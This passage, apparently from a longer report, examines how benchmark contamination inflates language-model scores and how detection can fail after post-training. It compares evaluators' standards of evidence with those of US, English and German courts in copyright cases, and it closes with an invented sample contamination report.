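Four copies added 6 to 16 points, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues saw almost no effect on MATH scores at 10 copies or fewer. A likely reason is the type of question. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by assigning the correct option a slightly higher probability than the others, but to benefit from a memorized MATH solution, it has to reproduce a chain of steps correctly.

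The inflation can also disappear as training continues. With 12 copies, the smallest model had an 18-point advantage on the seen questions after 40 tokens per parameter. After 300 tokens per parameter, Bordt and colleagues could no longer distinguish the advantage from zero. In another run, they added all the copies early, and the model eventually lost even the benefit of 144 copies as it trained on fresh data. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, some of the advantage remained.

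They found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, a much larger model. Four copies of four benchmarks raised its average score by 17 points, but after 13% of its remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Many commercial models also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so one early leak may well have no effect on their scores. But copies on the web are usually scattered through the training data, and in the smaller models evenly spread copies had the strongest effect. The OLMo-7B result may therefore understate how much contamination raises scores on popular benchmarks.

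These experiments also need a clean comparison model with the same amount of further training. Shihab and colleagues trained five pairs of models, each with one contaminated and one clean model. The contaminated models changed after training on answers alone, but the clean models changed in the same way, so contamination hadn't caused the apparent signal.

### Inflation that returns after further training

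Bordt and colleagues measured scores before post-training, and a benefit that has faded by then can return afterward. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the first 2 billion tokens and gave each model a clean counterpart. The contaminated models' scores spiked when they were trained on the test sets, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens the two versions scored about the same.

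The researchers then gave both versions the same post-training, which contained no test questions. They trained some models on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarded others for correct answers (reinforcement learning). The contaminated versions moved ahead again, by more than 2 points in all but one comparison and by as much as 4.

The individual differences are uncertain. By the researchers' own formula, the 95% interval for the difference between two GSM8K scores near 50% extends almost 4 points each way, so a 2-point gap could easily be chance. The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals. The formula also ignores random variation between training runs. The best evidence that exposure raised the scores is that the gap appeared in nearly every model and in both mathematics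 and programming.

The type of post-training also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning let the models gain some real ability from the leaked data. The HumanEval result supports this, but GSMPlus is weaker evidence because its problems are modified versions of leaked ones. An evaluator who used GSMPlus as the clean comparison would have underestimated the inflation.

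Evaluators therefore need to measure inflation in the finished model, even though they should usually run recitation tests on the base model. A developer who finds no inflation in a base model hasn't shown that the released chatbot's score is sound.

### When the trace and the benefit separate

Recitation and high probabilities don't track inflation closely enough for evaluators to skip most of this work. Among the models tested on GSM1k, those that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (1 would mean identical rankings). The Llemma models gave the test text a high probability and showed almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL gave the text a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training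 rewards leaked information about correct reasoning, even if the model never saw the problems.

The models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained with a single copy of MATH in the data are an extreme example of exposure leaving a trace without raising the score. Almost all of them assigned the test text a higher probability than the researchers extrapolated a clean model would, even with unlimited computing power.

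Contamination that raises scores but is hard to detect is more worrying for evaluators. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on contaminated data raised a Qwen model's average score on six benchmarks by 8.8 points. Reinforcement learning on clean data then made the contamination harder to detect. The AUC for detection using average loss fell from about 0.75 to 0.61, and with more training it approached the 0.5 expected from guessing.

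Most of the inflation remained after reinforcement learning. The contaminated model scored 5.0 points higher than a clean model that had the same reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report an inflation of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore publish a substantially inflated score for a model that passes most membership tests, even if nobody intended to hide the leak.

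Distillation may have a similar effect. After removing completions that other model families could also guess, Anand flagged only 0.2% to 3.4% of MATH-500 for the models that DeepSeek distilled from Qwen2.5-Math, depending on the model and prefix length. Anand raises the possibility that these models kept the benefit of contamination but lost the ability to recite the problems. Comparing their scores on MATH-500 and on new problems of similar difficulty would test this better than more prompting.

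Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest checking whether scores fall when the model's output is made more random. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, but only by a factor of about 2 in those trained on 10 copies or fewer. Scores fell most on long solutions, since one wrong token can derail a memorized sequence. The check is easy to run, but it's unproven for capable models, which can often recover from an odd choice of word by reasoning their way to the answer.

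### Tasks that ability alone can't solve

A flawed benchmark can provide unusually direct evidence of inflated scores. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A programmer could fix the problem correctly and still fail the tests by choosing a different name for the function.

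A model that passes such a test has either made a lucky guess or used information from outside the task. GPT-5.2's success on 31 nearly impossible tasks is therefore much better evidence of inflation than its ability to recite a fix. If exposure explains all 31, it added about 6 percentage points to the model's score on the 500 tasks. The true figure could be lower, because a model can sometimes guess a conventional name, or higher, because exposure may have helped with ordinary tasks too.

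About 82 of the 500 tasks have serious flaws, so a model without outside information should struggle to score much above 84%. A higher score would be a reason to suspect exposure, but it wouldn't show that the model had seen the benchmark. For example, one task requires an `edit_only` parameter that the model could have learned about from Django's public release notes. The source hardly matters to an evaluator, since the score would still overstate how well the model can fix an unfamiliar bug.

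### The plaintiff's version of the problem

Copyright plaintiffs face a similar gap in their evidence when a developer argues fair use. Cooper distinguishes memorization and extraction from market substitution, which occurs when people use a copy instead of buying or licensing the original. Extraction shows that a model can reproduce text, but not that anyone would use its output instead of buying the book.

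In the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments, the matching fragments came back scattered among other text and possibly out of order, so a reader would need the original to reassemble them. Cooper asks why anyone would spend hundreds of dollars to get a book's text this way when the book itself costs far less. This objection is much weaker for the near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* that Llama 3.1 70B produced.

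Harm can also occur without extraction. The flood of AI-written books that Judge Chhabria described in *Kadrey* wouldn't require a model to recite a sentence from its training data. Similarly, training on reworded benchmark items can raise a model's score even if the model can't recite the originals.

Plaintiffs have to estimate what sales would have been without the model, and they can't create a market without it for comparison, whereas Scale AI could commission new problems. They could still use controls, as the evaluators did, for example by comparing sales in genres with many AI-written books to sales in similar genres with few such books. Good matches would be hard to find, because the genres that attract the most AI-written books may already have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

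## Reporting a finding to a standard of proof

Someone who has run these tests still has to convince a court or the people who rely on a benchmark score. In an American federal court, the judge first decides whether a jury may hear the expert. Evaluators publish without this check, and their reports often leave out information that a judge would want. But the Munich court accepted evidence of memorization without the controls on unseen text that a careful evaluator would run, so each field could learn from the other.

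### How American judges screen experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable science away from juries. It suggested they consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Judges can weigh these factors as the case requires.

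Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that an expert be qualified and that the testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury.

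Bibas (2023), the judge in Thomson Reuters' suit against Ross, summarized the requirements for expert testimony as a qualified expert, a reliable method and a reasonable fit with the case. Memorization evidence is most likely to fail on fit. An expert may prove beyond doubt that a model recites a novel's first page, but that is little help in deciding whether the model threatens the novel's sales.

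The *Daubert* factors favor some memorization tests much more than others:

| Factor | Reproducing a long passage | Membership inference on one text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers have confirmed matches in known training data | Many studies, but often with old members and new non-members |
| Peer review | Extensive | Extensive |
| Error rate | Very low for long, distinctive text, and unseen controls can measure it | Varies with the kind of text |
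| Standards | At least 50 tokens | No agreed threshold or reference model |
| Acceptance | General | Disputed |

An expert who relied on five-word matches would have to explain to the judge why the 50-token standard that Cooper defends shouldn't apply.

Ertan and colleagues apply *Daubert* to membership inference and conclude that a test can't provide reliable evidence if a developer can defeat it by rewording the training data. That conclusion is too strong for positive results, because rewording makes the test miss texts that the developer used but doesn't make it flag more texts that the model never saw. The argument is much stronger against a developer who offers a negative result as proof of innocence. Their other objection, that a threshold set on one kind of text can give the wrong false-positive rate on another, is a more serious problem for a plaintiff.

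### A pending fight over a memorization expert

As of early December 2026, no American court seems to have ruled on whether a memorization expert may testify. The first ruling may come in a lawsuit by authors against the AI company MosaicML and its owner, Databricks. In July the defendants challenged a witness who, they said, had asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized works and repeated its answers (Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026)). In August a proposed class of authors, apparently in the same case, replied that their expert easily met the standard and that using a language model for testing was no reason to exclude him (Mealey's *Authors* (2026)).

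Judge Charles Breyer will consider motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley, on December 18, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). MosaicML admits downloading Books3, so the parties have less reason to argue about exposure than about what the model retained.

A language model may be a reliable judge, but somebody has to measure how often it is wrong. The authors' expert says the tested model memorizes both their works and their styles, so a judge model could easily mistake a good imitation for memorized text. The expert could measure that error rate by giving the judge model imitations of books published after the tested model's training and counting how often it labels them as memorized.

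In the authors' case against OpenAI, Judge Stein struck a supplemental expert report in October and barred the authors from relying on a market dilution study (PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026)). That order concerned harm to the market for books, so it gives little indication of how he would treat an extraction test.

### Proposed Rule 707

When an expert relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 already requires the expert to show that the tool is reliable. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap when ordinary witnesses testify about an AI system's output. Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying Rule 702's conditions to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Furman gives the example of a program that compares two works of art for similarity.

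The original draft of proposed Rule 707 covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments (UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*). Most commenters found the term too broad. In May 2026 the advisory committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, but decided not to advance the new version. The committee above it also declined to act in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed at all (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"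 the project.

The delay probably matters little for memorization evidence. Parties in copyright cases usually hire experts, so Rule 702 applies. A printout of ChatGPT reproducing an article also differs from the output that Rule 707 is meant to cover, because the plaintiff offers it as the alleged copy, not as a machine-generated opinion.

The draft's explanatory note is still useful to evaluators. It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its records are enough to reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can access the system. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used one model to judge others, and its report does not fully answer any of these questions.

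### How sure a court must be

A plaintiff in an American civil case generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A p-value below 5% doesn't meet this standard by itself, because the other evidence matters too.

Suppose a test has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. If other evidence puts the chance of exposure at 10%, a positive result raises it to 64%, which is enough for a preponderance. If the starting chance is only 2%, the same result raises it to about 25%, which is not enough. The starting chance has to be about 6% for a positive result to bring it to even odds.

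English courts use essentially the same standard, called the balance of probabilities. German judges have to be personally convinced that a claim is true. The Federal Court of Justice has described this as a degree of certainty that silences doubts without completely excluding them. German law attaches no number to it, but if a judge wanted 90% in this example, the probability of exposure before the test would have to be at least 36%.

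The three systems also use experts differently. In the United States, each side normally hires its own. In England, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever pays them, and the court can order both sides to share a single expert. German courts usually appoint the expert themselves. A neutral expert is less likely to run many tests and present only the most favorable result, but can still make a mistake that a determined opponent would have found.

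Evaluators don't have a fixed standard of proof, and they shouldn't necessarily adopt one. A researcher choosing a benchmark can act on a weak suspicion, while a public accusation against a developer requires much stronger evidence. An evaluator can support both uses by reporting how much the result should change a reader's estimate of the odds of exposure. If the test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies those odds by 80/5, or 16, and a negative result multiplies them by 20/95, or about 0.21. The 80% applies only to a leak of a particular size, so the evaluator has to report that size too.

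### What contamination reports leave out

Recent reports from the companies themselves contain much less than this:

| | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company checked | Whether training documents overlapped with benchmarks | Whether three models could recall tasks and fixes |
| Threshold | Five exact question-and-answer pairs, or more than 40% overlap in 20-token windows | A rating of "strong" from a judge model |
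| Error rate | None | None |
| Negative results | "Low levels" for many benchmarks, without figures | Fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, without rates |

In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted that some leakage is inevitable, but a reader can't use that admission to correct a score. The overlap rates and recalculated scores in OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3 were more useful.

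Shihab and colleagues are much more open about failure. They report that a text-only classifier could separate members from non-members in all six of their first comparisons, because the two groups came from different text collections. They also set a rule that a finding of "no evidence" can be interpreted only alongside the test's power and the results of its validity checks. Companies could follow this rule without revealing any training data.

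### What evaluators could borrow from courts

Expert witnesses in American courts must normally disclose their opinions, their reasons, and the facts or data they considered. Evaluators could easily do the same. Cooper and colleagues define an extraction procedure by the model, the way it chooses tokens, the rule for selecting prompts, the score, and the rule for claiming memorization. These five parts are a good list of what to disclose, and evaluators should add complete logs, including failed attempts.

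Because the code for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* was released, Cooper was able to find that it splits words at punctuation. It counts "don't" as two words, so a match of "five words" can contain fewer than five. Readers who saw only a headline number would probably have missed this.

Full disclosure is riskier for a private benchmark, because publishing the prompts could leak the questions into future training data. Evaluators could instead give the full logs to an outside expert who agrees to keep them confidential, as courts do with trade secrets.

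Opposing experts are harder to arrange. Cooper sent criticisms of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* to its lead author in March 2026, before the paper was public, but stopped after the first round, which Cooper felt had gone badly. A witness in court can't end the exchange so easily, because the other side's lawyers can keep asking questions. The tested model's developer is the evaluator's natural opponent, because it has a strong reason to look for mistakes and can search the training data. Evaluators should send developers the code and results before publication, and publish any reply. Developers would have to keep the tested version available so that others can repeat the test.

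Stating an error rate is the easiest change to make, because anyone who can run a completion test can also run it on unseen items, usually with little extra work.

#### Making the developer answer

Courts sometimes expect a defendant to explain itself once the plaintiff has made a reasonable case. In *Designers Guild v. Russell Williams* (2000), a British dispute over fabric designs, Lord Millett wrote that once a claimant shows enough similarity and prior access, the defendant must satisfy the judge that the similarities didn't come from copying. German courts may require a defendant to supply details that only it can know, and may treat the claim as admitted if it doesn't.

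For benchmarks, the evaluator would first present a positive test with proper controls. The developer, as the only party that can easily search the training data, would then have to do so and report how many benchmark items it found under a stated rule.

No court enforces the request, but the organizations that publish rankings could mark a score as unexplained until the developer answers. They would need a strict threshold. With 50 models and 20 benchmarks, there are 1,000 combinations to test. Even if no model were contaminated, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 50 false alarms, and a 0.1% rate about one.

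#### Length rules don't transfer

The 50-token minimum and the news publishers' 16-word condition suit prose, but the endings of most MATH-500 questions are too short for either. An evaluator who adopted either rule would find almost no contamination in benchmarks with short questions, however much had leaked.

The rules exist to keep chance matches rare, and evaluators can do that directly by measuring how often unseen items match.

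### What courts could borrow from evaluators

Control texts newer than the model would improve nearly every memorization claim in court. A plaintiff's expert who tests an old novel should run the same prompts on comparable books published after the model was trained, and a judge deciding whether the method is reliable could fairly ask why an expert hadn't done so. The expert would also have to check the new books for quotations from older text.

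Comparing models is less useful in court, because the leading commercial models tend to reproduce the same famous books. If several developers trained on the same pirated copy, each could point to the others and argue that the text must be easy to predict. A better comparison would be a model that finished training before the book came out, although an older model may be worse at predicting text in general.

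Courts should also ask about the statistical power of a party's test whenever the party relies on finding little or nothing. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of news articles in 20 million conversations, or about 1.2 per million. If the sample is representative, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. The search helps estimate how often users receive copies, but it has very little power to detect memorization.

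The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is too weak to settle the question, so a plaintiff can lose because of a low-power test. The judge still shouldn't treat that test as evidence that no memorization occurred.

Publishing the test plan before seeing the results, known as preregistration, would be valuable but difficult. American rules generally let a party withhold the work of consulting experts who don't testify. A party could therefore have one expert try thousands of prompts and hire another to present the successful ones. An opponent who learned only about the second expert's work would underestimate the chance of a false positive.

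Lawyers will resist revealing their test plans early. A judge could instead let both sides explore freely at first, then order them to exchange plans under seal before either runs its final tests. Each side would have to confirm its best findings on passages it hadn't already tried.

A plan made in advance also makes failures visible. Shihab and colleagues set two criteria for claiming that their predictions of power worked across different settings. They later had to report that they couldn't evaluate the second as written because the intervals they had calculated weren't suitable for it. A lawyer would be tempted to leave that out of an expert report written only after the results were known.

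### A sample report

The benchmark, model and results in this example are invented. The report tests solutions, so its targets meet the 50-token standard. It makes separate claims about exposure and the score because the evidence for them is not equally strong.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M's training data contained some of Benchmark B's 500 mathematics problems with their published solutions. The evaluator makes no claim about whether the developer included them deliberately. |
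| Access | Token probabilities from the base model and answers from the chat model. No access to the training data. |
| Plan | The evaluator published the procedure, thresholds and main test before running either model, and chose only this model and benchmark. |
| Controls | After Model M's release, the benchmark's writers produced 520 new problems and solutions under the original instructions. The evaluator discarded 20 that resembled older problems online. A classifier that used only the text could barely tell the other 500 from the benchmark (AUC 0.52, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.56). |
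| Procedure | The evaluator gave the base model each problem and the first line of its solution, then calculated the average log-probability of the next 50 tokens. |
| Main result | The benchmark's solutions scored higher than the controls on average. None of 9,999 random reassignments of the 1,000 scores to the two groups produced as large a difference, so p = 0.0001. The plan required a p-value of 1% or less. |
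| Individual items | 140 items beat the fifth-highest control. |
| Error rate | This threshold has a 1% false-positive rate on average. With these particular controls, the rate is probably between 0.3% and 2%, which would mean about 2 to 10 false alarms if the model had seen none of the 500 items. |
| Power | The main test had about an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 20% of the items if seen items score one standard deviation higher than unseen ones, or a leak of 40% if they score half a standard deviation higher. The formula behind these figures tends to be optimistic. |
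| Negative results | The benchmark's published order was no more probable than shuffled orders (p = 0.41). The chat model completed no question word for word. |
| Score effect | The chat model solved 82.4% of the benchmark and 74.2% of the new problems, a difference of 8.2 points. A model older than the benchmark solved 61.0% and 60.2%, so the new problems may be slightly harder. Subtracting that difference leaves 7.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 15.3. |
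| Developer's reply | The developer received the code, logs and results 30 days before publication. It replied that it removes exact copies of benchmark problems but did not say how many items remained in its data. |
| Conclusion | The evidence for exposure is very strong. Some score inflation is more likely than not, but the interval includes zero, so the evaluator does not recommend a corrected score. |
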